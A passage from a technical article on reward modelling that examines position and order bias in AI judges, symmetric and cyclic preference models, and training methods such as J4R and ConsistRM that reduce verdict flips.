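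By contrast, some of the AI judges had clear order effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an order term of about −0.9 on labelled advertisements, a strong lean towards the second response. At that size, ignoring order would shrink the fitted reward difference between close responses by about 18%, even in balanced data. Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first response, with a term between 0.2 and 0.5 across the two conditions. A single order term for a mixed group of judges would average these opposite leanings, so it is better to fit one per judge, or per human annotator if each has labelled enough comparisons.

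Both parameters are still constants in this model. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lets ties and order effects vary with the strength of the competitors.

### Symmetric and asymmetric grades

Rao and Kupper's rule has two cut-points, −c and c. Adding more cut-points extends it to graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses this ordered-logit model with six cut-points for seven grades, and presents it as the first principled framework for training reward models on such labels. The statistics date back to at least 1992, when Agresti's *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* modelled paired comparisons on scales that run from strong preference for one treatment to strong preference for the other, with Bradley-Terry as the special case of two grades.

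The symmetric version of the model has three cut-points to estimate, and the asymmetric version has six. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained both versions on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The symmetric version had the higher average score in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark. Across all 12, it scored 3.5 percentage points higher on average. The paper takes this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric.

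The result is a good reason to start with symmetric cut-points, but it is weak evidence about how people judge responses. The benchmarks check only whether the better response gets the higher reward, which doesn't depend on the cut-points after training. Overfitting from three extra parameters also seems unlikely to lower the score of a model this size by as much as 7.9 points. Only one score is reported for each combination, so random variation between training runs probably explains part of the gap.

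The benchmarks might not detect an order effect either. If the training data list the responses in display order, an order term of o shifts all six cut-points by −o. The asymmetric model can fit that shift in its cut-points, but in the symmetric model the shift affects the rewards. If the order was random, though, it mainly shrinks the rewards without changing their ranking, and the benchmarks measure only the ranking.

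A more direct test would compare how well the models predict held-out human grades, with the responses in the order annotators saw them. It should include a third model, with symmetric cut-points plus an order term. This model has four parameters for the grades instead of the asymmetric model's six, and it separates an order effect from other asymmetries. If it predicts as well as the asymmetric model and better than the symmetric one, the asymmetry is an order effect. If the asymmetric model still predicts better, annotators are using the grades differently for the two positions, for example by calling the second response "much better" less readily than they do the first.

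## Preference models that are symmetric by construction

Balancing the display order, or fitting an order term, deals with a bias in the labels. The team must still choose a form for the preferences themselves, and the usual scalar reward model assumes more than symmetry. Let s(A,B) be the log-odds that people prefer A to B. Symmetry requires only that

s(B,A) = −s(A,B).

A scalar reward model meets this condition by setting s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B), but the same subtraction also gives

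s(A,B) + s(B,C) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) = s(A,C),

which rules out cycles.

A scalar reward model is more constrained than a general symmetric model. For n responses to one prompt, a symmetric model can have a separate score for every pair, which gives n(n − 1)/2 free values. A scalar model has only n − 1, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. With three responses, the symmetric model has 3 free values and the scalar model has 2. With ten, they have 45 and 9.

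### Subtracting the swapped score

One way to keep symmetry without transitivity is to take any function f that reads both responses and define

s(A,B) = f(A,B) − f(B,A).

The log-odds that A beats B are f(A,B) − f(B,A), which changes sign when the two responses are swapped, whatever f is. The model reduces to a scalar reward model if f depends only on its first response, but it can produce cycles if f depends on both. For example, suppose f is 0.35 for (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A), and −0.35 for the reversed pairs. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.7, or about 67% of the time.

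This form can express every symmetric score, since setting f to half of s returns s. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023) use this identity to design a neural network in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning*. The same subnetwork processes the pair in both orders, and the network clips the two outputs to a fixed range and subtracts one from the other. They prove that the best possible predictor has this antisymmetric form whenever swapping the two items along with their labels leaves the loss unchanged. Each label in their setting belongs to an item, not a position, so the proof does not cover labels with an order effect.

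A team can still add an order term, o, to a model that allows cycles, but the term is harder to estimate than in a Bradley-Terry model. In a Bradley-Terry model, a loop of three comparisons in which each response comes first once reveals the order effect, because the rewards cancel. In a model that allows cycles, the scores need not cancel. If the three responses are equally good and o = 0.5, the first response wins 62% of the time in each comparison, and the model can fit these results perfectly as a cycle in people's preferences, even without the order term. The team then needs comparisons in both orders, or an order randomised independently of the text.

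Computation is the other cost. To compare ten responses with each other, f has to read 90 ordered pairs, while a scalar model reads ten responses once each. (Averaging an existing judge's outputs over both orders costs the same, but here the model already uses the subtracted score during training.)

### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, allow cycles while still reading each response separately. Their General Preference Model turns a response into a vector instead of a single number. In the smallest version, A becomes (a₁, a₂), B becomes (b₁, b₂), and

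s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The score is f(A,B) − f(B,A) with f(A,B) = a₁b₂, which gives a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. In the paper, a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates A's vector by 90 degrees, and the score is the dot product of the result with B's vector. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that reflecting it across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry, so swapping A and B changes the sign of the score. Larger versions use vectors of 4, 6 or 8 numbers and sum one such term for each pair of coordinates.

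Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the second coordinate is always 1. A is then (r(A), 1) and B is (r(B), 1), so the formula gives r(A) − r(B).

To get a cycle, place three responses evenly around a circle:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

The scores are

s(A,B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B,C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

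s(C,A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 0.80 lowers each probability to two thirds, which reproduces the cycle of three types of people described earlier. The model does this scaling with a component that calculates a weight for each pair of coordinates from the prompt.

The extra freedom is useful even when preferences contain no cycles. With A at 0°, B at 60° and C at 120°, the scores s(A,B), s(B,C) and s(A,C) are all 0.866. The ranking is transitive, but A beats C only 70% of the time, compared with the 85% that Bradley-Terry would require.

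Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any symmetric table of log-odds among n responses. The proof applies to a fixed list of responses, but a trained model has to compute its vectors from the text, and the vectors in their models have at most eight numbers.

### Does the extra freedom help?

The paper tests models on cyclic preferences using four small datasets of 216 to 363 examples. The datasets are built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each cycle consists of three responses, with the criterion changing from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on instruction following. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in every dataset, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted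 50.0% to 62.9%.

According to the abstract, any Bradley-Terry model behaves like "a random guess" on cyclic preferences, but only one of the four results fits that description. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so its maximum accuracy is 66.7% if the test covers all three. The other three results (61.6%, 62.4% and 62.9%) are close to that limit. The test comparisons came from the same small datasets as the training comparisons, and the models were trained for 50 epochs. The experiment is good evidence that the General Preference Model can fit cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them, because the cycles come from changing the question.

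On RewardBench, the best version of the General Preference Model beat the Bradley-Terry model by 7.4 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter base model (82.3% against 74.9%) and by 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one (91.9% against 90.6%). Cycles seem unlikely to explain these gains, since a scalar reward can order any collection of unconnected pairs correctly. The training loss for the General Preference Model also divides the score by 0.1 before applying the logistic function, while the Bradley-Terry loss does not. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier optimisation rather than a better description of preferences.

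Zhang and colleagues used General Preference Models and Bradley-Terry reward models to train Llama 3 8B over three rounds, with two training methods and two sizes of preference model. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. After the third round, training with the General Preference Model gave higher win rates than training with Bradley-Terry rewards in all four settings, but lower win rates in all four after adjustment for length. In one setting, responses averaged 3,249 tokens with the General Preference Model and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry rewards. Annotators and AI judges often favour longer responses, so I would not read the higher raw win rates as better alignment with what people want.

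### What Bradley-Terry recovers when it is wrong

If people's preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model recovers the true reward differences as the data grow, under conditions on the smoothness of the reward and the size of the network. If preferences don't follow it, the fit still converges to something, and the condition for the minimum of the loss shows what. Give each response its own free score, and let w(A,B) be the share of comparisons that pair A with B. At the minimum, for every response A,

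sum over B of w(A,B) × [P(A preferred to B) − σ(r(A) − r(B))] = 0.

The fit therefore matches each response's overall win rate in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against each opponent. When all pairs appear equally often, the rewards rank the responses by their average win rate.

That ranking can contradict a direct comparison even when there is no cycle. Suppose that A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C easily:

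| Comparison | True preference | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

A wins a majority against every other response, but B gets the highest reward because B's average win rate is 70%, compared with 55% for A. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. B is the better choice against a randomly chosen alternative, but A is better if the aim is to find the response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

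The fitted rewards also depend on which comparisons the team collected. With the same preferences as before, if 80% of the comparisons pair A with B and the other two pairs make up 10% each, A's reward comes out about 0.1 higher than B's. Munos and colleagues point out that the rewards similarly depend on the language model that generated the responses, because a fitted reward implicitly compares a response with the others in its training data. New responses from an updated model can therefore change the best-fitting rewards. A model with a separate score for every pair avoids this problem given unlimited data, since its best prediction for each pair is the true probability. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on kinds of response that are rare in training.

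### Training without the symmetry constraint

Sun and colleagues instead simplify the training. They argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", which means giving the higher reward to whichever of two responses is truly better. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. In best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, all such transformations lead to the same choice.

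Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It reads one response at a time and predicts whether that response won or lost its comparison, and its log-odds s serve as the reward. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected)),

where Bradley-Terry has −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Nothing requires the two predictions to be opposites, so the classifier can give both responses in a comparison a better than even chance of winning. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

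Only the training loss drops the symmetry constraint. The classifier still assigns one number to each response, so a preference based on the difference between two of these numbers is symmetric and transitive, as in Bradley-Terry.

The paper's bound for this method is simple. A comparison can go wrong only if the classifier misjudges the winner or the loser, so

share of comparisons with at least one error ≤ error rate on winners + error rate on losers.

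With error rates of 10% and 12%, the classifier judges both responses correctly, and so ranks them correctly, in at least 78% of comparisons. (The paper states the inequality for rates of agreement, which is also true, but in that form it limits how good the classifier can be rather than how bad.) The bound is often loose because a classifier can misjudge one response and still rank the pair correctly, for example by giving the winner an 80% chance and the loser a 70% chance.

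A second result uses a model's agreement with the labels to put a lower bound on its agreement with the true order. If a model matches a share 1 − δε of the labels, and annotators are accurate enough on all but a share κ of comparisons, the model gets the true order right at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the time. With δ and ε both at 0.05, the model has to match 99.75% of the labels, and its guaranteed accuracy is only 75% minus κ. Real preference labels are too inconsistent for any model to match them that closely, so the result is of little practical use.

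### What 12,000 simulated runs found

The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues generated responses with three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing "golden" reward model provided the preference labels. They varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, the error rate from 5% to 38%, and how they chose pairs of responses. They ran each setting with five random seeds, for a total of over 12,000 runs.

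The study compared a Bradley-Terry network with two classifiers, a neural network and a set of decision trees. All three used fixed text embeddings as input, so each run needed only a CPU. For each test prompt, each reward model then selected the response it scored highest out of 500, and the golden reward model scored the selected responses.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

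The simulated annotators chose the truly better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the gap in golden reward and β sets their accuracy. This is a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of βr. The classifiers did better even though Bradley-Terry was the correct model of the data, which suggests that they are easier to fit rather than better at describing preferences. The labels also contained no order effects, ties or stable disagreements, and the reward models were much smaller than the fine-tuned language models that developers normally use. It remains open whether the classifiers would keep their advantage with larger models and labels that have these features.

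### When order is not enough

The argument for order consistency depends on how developers use the reward. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy chooses them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If a reward model preserves the order but raises the middle reward to 1.9, the shares become 7%, 44% and 49%. This change would not affect best-of-N sampling, the only method used in the experiments.

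The argument fails more clearly when a team needs calibrated probabilities, so that responses given a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their approach sacrifices calibration. If A beats B 70% of the time and neither is compared with any other response, the ideal classifier gives A log-odds of 0.85 and B log-odds of −0.85. The difference of 1.69 is twice the true log-odds of A beating B and implies that A wins 84% of the time.

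A team could use held-out comparisons to rescale the differences, but the right factor varies between prompts. For three responses with true rewards of 2, 0 and −2 that are compared equally often, the classifier exaggerates the differences by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. A single correction for the whole dataset would leave predictions overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others.

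The classifier can even rank responses in the wrong order if their opponents differ in quality. A response with a reward of 1 wins 27% of its comparisons against opponents with a reward of 2. A worse response, with a reward of 0, wins 88% against opponents with a reward of −2, so the classifier would rank it higher. Bradley-Terry can avoid this error because it takes the opponents' rewards into account. Pairing responses at random also prevents it, since a better response then has a higher chance of winning on average.

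### Why Nash learning assumes symmetry

Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, needs both the probabilities and their symmetry. It has no reward model. Two policies (language models, seen as distributions over responses) compete, and a preference model decides how often each one wins. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

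maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Symmetry makes the second player's payoff 1 − P(π preferred to π′), so the two payoffs always sum to 1. It also makes the players' positions interchangeable, so a policy scores one half against itself. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some policy scores at least one half against every opponent. When both players use that policy, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Symmetry also simplifies training, because the updates for one player describe both.

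In a preference cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture of responses. Take the three types of people from the earlier example, but let type 1 make up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each. The equilibrium chooses y1 and y2 34.3% of the time each and y3 31.3% of the time. Maximising a Bradley-Terry reward would always choose y1, or always y2 if type 1 were instead slightly more common than the others. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model spreads the choices out. The fitted rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are about 0.02, −0.02 and 0, so with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a uniform starting model, their shares would be about 40%, 27% and 33%.

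Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Its best version beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 59.8% of comparisons. They caution that this does not show that either approach is better, because the two relied on different learned models.

The guarantees no longer hold if the learned preference model depends on the order of the responses. Suppose the trained policy's response always comes first, and the model's bias towards the first response is strongest when both responses are of type B, perhaps because they are long and hard to tell apart. The table shows the trained policy's win rate under the learned model, before and after averaging over both orders.

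| Policy's response | Against A, as learned | Against B, as learned | Against A, averaged | Against B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.50 |

A is the better choice against either opponent under the averaged payoffs, but B is better against either under the payoffs as learned. Training would therefore push the policy towards B, which loses to A 52.5% of the time once order is balanced. An opponent trying to hold the policy's score down would choose A, so the two players no longer have the same best policy, and training a policy against copies of itself no longer finds the equilibrium of the game. A win rate above one half is also no longer evidence of improvement, since a policy that always gives B has a 70% win rate against an identical copy of itself.

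A constant bias towards the first position would do less damage. If reading a response first added 0.1 to every entry in the averaged table, A would still be the better choice, and only the win rates would be misleading. The harm comes from bias that varies with the responses, so a preference model's average bias doesn't show whether the model is safe to train against.

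## Models that read both responses: measuring and reducing order sensitivity

A preference model that is not symmetric by construction can change which response it prefers when their order is swapped. This includes most AI judges, which are language models that read a prompt, two responses and some instructions, then generate a verdict, often after written reasoning. Developers therefore have to measure how often the verdicts for the two orders conflict.

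### Flip rate and consistent accuracy

To measure order sensitivity, a developer runs the judge twice on each comparison in a test set, once with the better response first and once with it second. This gives an accuracy for each order and two other measures. The flip rate is the share of comparisons on which the judge picks a different response after the swap. Consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks the better response in both orders.

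Suppose a judge gives these verdicts on 100 comparisons:

| | Right when the better response is second | Wrong when the better response is second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the better response is first | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong when the better response is first | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The judge would score 90% on a test that always put the better response first, but only 55%, just above chance, on one that always put it second. Its flip rate is 45% and its consistent accuracy is 50%.

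If the judge has to name a winner, it is right in exactly one order on every comparison that flips. So

average accuracy over the two orders = consistent accuracy + half the flip rate,

which here is 50% + 22.5% = 72.5%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would have an average accuracy of 50% but a consistent accuracy of only 25%. This matters when reading published scores. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, report a consistent accuracy of 50.3% for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions with one correct and one incorrect response each. That looks like guessing, but it is twice what guessing would score.

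Some papers report only the accuracy in each order. Consistent accuracy is at most the lower of the two, and the flip rate is at least the gap between them. On mathematical proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B has an accuracy of 94.9% in one order and 9.8% in the other, so its consistent accuracy is at most 9.8%.

However, a judge with a small accuracy gap between the two orders can still have a high flip rate. If a benchmark stores the better response first in half of its comparisons, a judge that always picks the first response will score 50% in both the stored and reversed orders, even though it flips on every comparison.

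### Recent measurements

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five judges on six benchmarks with the responses in the stored order, the reverse order and a random mix. RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before its verdict, showed the largest difference. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can identify the response that follows explicit instructions, it scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, must therefore be between 5.4% and 29.6%. It scored 51.0% in the random mix, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the effect of order and seen a judge that seemed to be guessing. Averaged over the six benchmarks, RRM-7B's score varied by 22 points between orders. Two versions of another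 reasoning judge, RM-R1-7B, varied by about 5 and 6 points.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) measured flip rates on 534 JudgeBench comparisons. The rates were 50% for Qwen3-1.7B, 32% for Qwen3-4B, 37% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judges always generated their most likely next token, which should make repeated runs identical. In a check on 100 comparisons, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the two responses changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. Variation between repeated runs therefore cannot explain these flips.

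The judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the stable comparisons and on 47% to 51% of those that flipped. The figure for flipped comparisons is little evidence of the judges' quality, because it has to average 50% over the two orders. The figure for stable comparisons is more worrying, because it means the judges were wrong at least 31% of the time even when the order made no difference. Combining it with the flip rates gives a consistent accuracy between about 30% and 47% for all four judges.

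All four are small models. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested a wider range of judges on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. The judges rated each pair on five criteria and could declare a tie. The table shows six of the twelve:

| Judge | Chose first position both times | Chose second position both times | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
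| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

(The others were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4-mini.)

On average, the judges favoured the first position, but GPT-5 favoured the second. Qwen3-32B had almost no average position bias, yet its verdict changed on 32% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped. In about two thirds of those changes, it gave a tie in one order and picked a response in the other. A judge with an average position bias near zero can therefore still give unstable verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one output per order, so some of the verdicts might have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

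The human labels in PRIMEAPE are also uneven, with annotators choosing response A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. A judge that favours the first position will therefore agree with the annotators more often in the original order than in the reverse, however well it evaluates the responses.

Order sensitivity seems lower in newer judges, at least on easier material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) ran 1,850 comparisons in both orders, 1,500 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench. JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each answer and no text, changed its verdict on 95 (5.1%). GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge in the study.

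### Random order and both orders in training

One remedy that adds no training compute is to randomise the order of the responses in the judge's training data. If the preferred response comes first in half of the examples, choosing by position is no more accurate than guessing. Each comparison still appears in only one order, though, so the judge is not directly trained to prefer the same response in both orders.

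Xu and colleagues trained their judge, Rubric-ARM, this way. Its scores varied by only 1.3 points between orders, and they credit the random order for much of this. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random order, because there is no version of Rubric-ARM trained in a fixed order. The judges it beat differ from it in training data, method and, in some cases, starting model. Rubric-ARM also writes a list of criteria before it judges. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge, does the same, and its scores varied by only 2.5 points without reinforcement learning.

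Swap augmentation includes every comparison twice, once in each order, and adjusts the label so that the same response stays preferred. The preferred response then comes first in exactly half of the examples, and no feature that is the same in both orders can predict which position wins. A model that fitted these examples perfectly would be symmetric on them, but its preference could still change with the order on new comparisons. Swap augmentation doubles the dataset, and also the training time unless developers cut something else.

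### J4R: linking the two orders

With swap augmentation, the training algorithm treats the two copies of each pair as unrelated examples. *J4R* argues that this is a weakness in reinforcement learning, and the method's arithmetic shows why.

The standard algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge generates a group of verdicts on the same comparison, and each verdict earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong (plus a small reward for correct formatting). The algorithm then computes

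advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely. Now take a judge that always picks the first response. When the better response is first, every verdict in the group is right. When it is second, every verdict in that group is wrong. Within each group the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from either copy. The strongest order bias produces no training signal at all.

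J4R generates 32 verdicts per comparison, 16 in each order. It computes one advantage within each set of 16 and another over all 32, then adds them. For a judge that always picks the first response, the mean reward and standard deviation across all 32 verdicts are both 0.5. Correct verdicts therefore get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so training discourages choosing the first response when it is worse.

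The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter judge with each method on about 10,000 comparisons. The table shows results on ReasoningJudgeBench, their benchmark of 1,483 comparisons. The last column adds half the flip rate to the consistent accuracy. This calculation assumes that every run produced a verdict.

| Training | Training time | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
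|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.7% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| Balanced order | 1× | 41.3% | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| Both orders as separate examples | 2× | 42.0% | 22.1% | 53.0% |
| Both orders linked (J4R) | 1× | 45.0% | 19.5% | 54.8% |

J4R has the highest consistent accuracy, at half the training time of the full version of swap augmentation. Nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer flips, since consistent accuracy rose by 7.4 points while average accuracy over the two orders rose by only 1.4. On JudgeBench, the corresponding gains were 7.7 and 1.6 points.

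J4R's lead over the simpler methods may also be fragile. With 24 verdicts per comparison instead of 32, its consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench fell to 40.7%, just below the result for balanced order with 32. With 64 verdicts, it was 44.7%. Either the method needs large groups of verdicts or results vary considerably between training runs. Using the pooled advantage alone barely improved on the starting judge.

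The training data covered only mathematics and logical reasoning, which made the judge worse at chat despite the consistent training. Its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a benchmark of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions. A second judge, trained the same way from a weaker starting model, improved on both.

### ConsistRM: training on a judge's own verdicts

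Consistency can also supply the labels. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a judge on its own verdicts, in four steps:

1. The judge generates eight verdicts on a comparison, each with a written critique.
2. The method averages the verdicts and adds the average of the labels it gave the same comparison in earlier rounds. The sign of the total becomes the new label.
3. Each verdict earns +1 if it matches that label and −1 if it doesn't.
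4. Matching verdicts earn an extra 0.1 if their critiques are among the most similar in meaning to the rest.

ConsistRM raised Qwen3-4B's consistent accuracy from 50.0% to 56.1% on JudgeBench and from 69.7% to 74.2% on RewardBench. Ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels reached 51.1% and 71.4%. On RewardBench's usual test, ConsistRM's gain was smaller, from 78.6% to 80.3%, which again suggests that much of the improvement was in stability.

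It is not obvious why ConsistRM reduces order sensitivity, because no step compares the two orders. If position leads the judge to pick the first response in six of eight verdicts, the label will usually match those six, and training will strengthen the bias. Liang and colleagues do not test what prevents this. I consider ConsistRM's results on these benchmarks promising, but I would still check any judge trained this way in both orders.

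The paper describes the method as free of human annotation, but the researchers used human labels to filter the training data, removing every comparison on which all eight of the starting model's verdicts matched the human label.

### Averaging both orders

Training can make flips rarer but cannot rule them out. Averaging can. Let p₁ be the judge's probability of choosing A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability when A comes second. The averaged preferences are

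P(A preferred to B) = (p₁ + p₂)/2

P(B preferred to A) = ((1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂))/2,

and they always sum to 1. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the same winner, though usually a different degree of confidence. Either way, every comparison needs two calls to the judge.

Averaging removes the influence of position but adds no information about the responses. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3, the average of 0.6 leans towards A, because the judge favoured A more strongly in one order than it favoured B in the other. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, the judge was following position alone. The average is then 0.5, which accurately reflects the judge's lack of preference between the responses but doesn't identify the better one.

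When the judge returns verdicts instead of probabilities, averaging over the two orders turns every flip into a tie. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives an expected accuracy equal to the consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate. For the judge in the first table, that is 72.5%, the same as for a single call in random order. The second call is still useful because it shows which verdicts depended on the order.

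Some of those calls may be avoidable. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations just before its verdict. Given one comparison that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier ranked the flipping one as riskier 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test how many calls this would save, and the method cannot be used with a closed model whose activations developers cannot read.

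A judge's stated confidence is easier to obtain. Only 3 of JEV's 95 flips had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Li and colleagues ran JEV in both orders, accepted its verdict when its confidence passed a threshold fixed in advance, and sent the remaining comparisons to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new comparisons, 31% went to GPT-6 Astra, and the combined method was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for every comparison, at 41% of the fee. The saving shrinks on hard material such as JudgeBench, where 65% of comparisons went to GPT-6 Astra. Confidence was also a less reliable guide when the worse response had a more elaborate style.

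### Does removing order bias improve agreement with people?

Averaging should mainly help judges with a strong order bias, since there is little to remove when the bias is small. The closest evidence concerns the order of score descriptions rather than the order of responses. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open-weight judges to score single texts by choosing from a list of descriptions, one for each score. Some judges favoured descriptions near the top of the list, and others favoured those near the bottom.

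The researchers compared ten judgements with the list in varied orders against ten with the list in its usual order. They measured how well the average score correlated with human ratings on two datasets, HANNA (stories) and SummEval (summaries). Varying the order clearly improved the correlation in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and the other 4 were inconclusive. The correlation rose by 0.075 and 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B, which strongly favoured the top of the list. For Qwen3.5-9B on the stories, the estimated change was slightly negative, at −0.009.

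Xu and colleagues conclude that varying the order improves human agreement only for judges with a strong bias. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but GPT-OSS-120B chose the two positions almost equally often and its agreement still rose by 0.018 on the summaries. Part of the gain may be unrelated to bias, because the judges ran by default at temperature 0, where ten repeats in one order should give nearly the same score, while ten different orders give somewhat different scores to average. Random orders also worked about as well as balanced ones, and three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

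This matches the J4R results, where removing a large share of the flips barely changed the average accuracy, although none of it directly tests the effect of response order.

### When an AI judge labels the training data

Order bias in a judge matters more when its verdicts are used to train another model. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response 48 percentage points more often than the second. If a developer always put the same language model's responses first, a reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to reward that language model's style, as with the bulleted lists in the earlier example.

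Language models, guided by human annotations, curated much of the preference data for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models. The developers took the usual precaution of randomising the order in which these AI annotators saw the two responses. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so its preference cannot change with their order. Order bias can therefore affect it only through the labels, and with random order that bias acts mainly as label noise.

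Randomizing the order can still leave a lot of noise. The judge in the first table would mislabel 27.5% of comparisons, which is the 5% it gets wrong in both orders plus half of the 45% where its choice flips when the order is swapped. If human labels are also available, a method such as *DIAL* can estimate each judge's order effect and remove it from the combined scores.

Another option is to run both orders and discard every comparison whose verdict changes. Xu and colleagues do this when they use Rubric-ARM to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. For the judge in the table, this would raise the share of correct labels from 72.5% to 91% (50 of the 55 that remain). But it would remove almost half the data, probably including most of the close comparisons. A stable verdict can also be wrong, as the 60%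 to 69% agreement on JudgeBench shows.

For reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues keep verdicts that flip when the response order is swapped, and average them. The judge compares each new response with a reference response in both orders, and the reward is 1 if the new response wins twice, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it never wins. If the judge chooses by position alone, every response gets 0.5, so that prompt provides no training signal rather than a misleading one.

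A model that, like the judge, reads both responses together can learn the judge's position bias even if the judge's display order was randomised. If the training file keeps each pair in the order the judge saw, the labels will favour the first position, and the new model will learn the same bias because it can see which response is first. To prevent this, developers need to shuffle the pairs again before training, independently of the order the judge saw, or include each pair in both orders.

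## What label noise does to a reward model

If display order is random, position bias reaches a scalar reward model mainly as wrong labels. Misread prompts, lapses of attention and guesses on close comparisons have the same result. The simplest account treats all of these errors alike. Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers A on careful judgement, and suppose that each label then flips with probability e. The share of labels for A is

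p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

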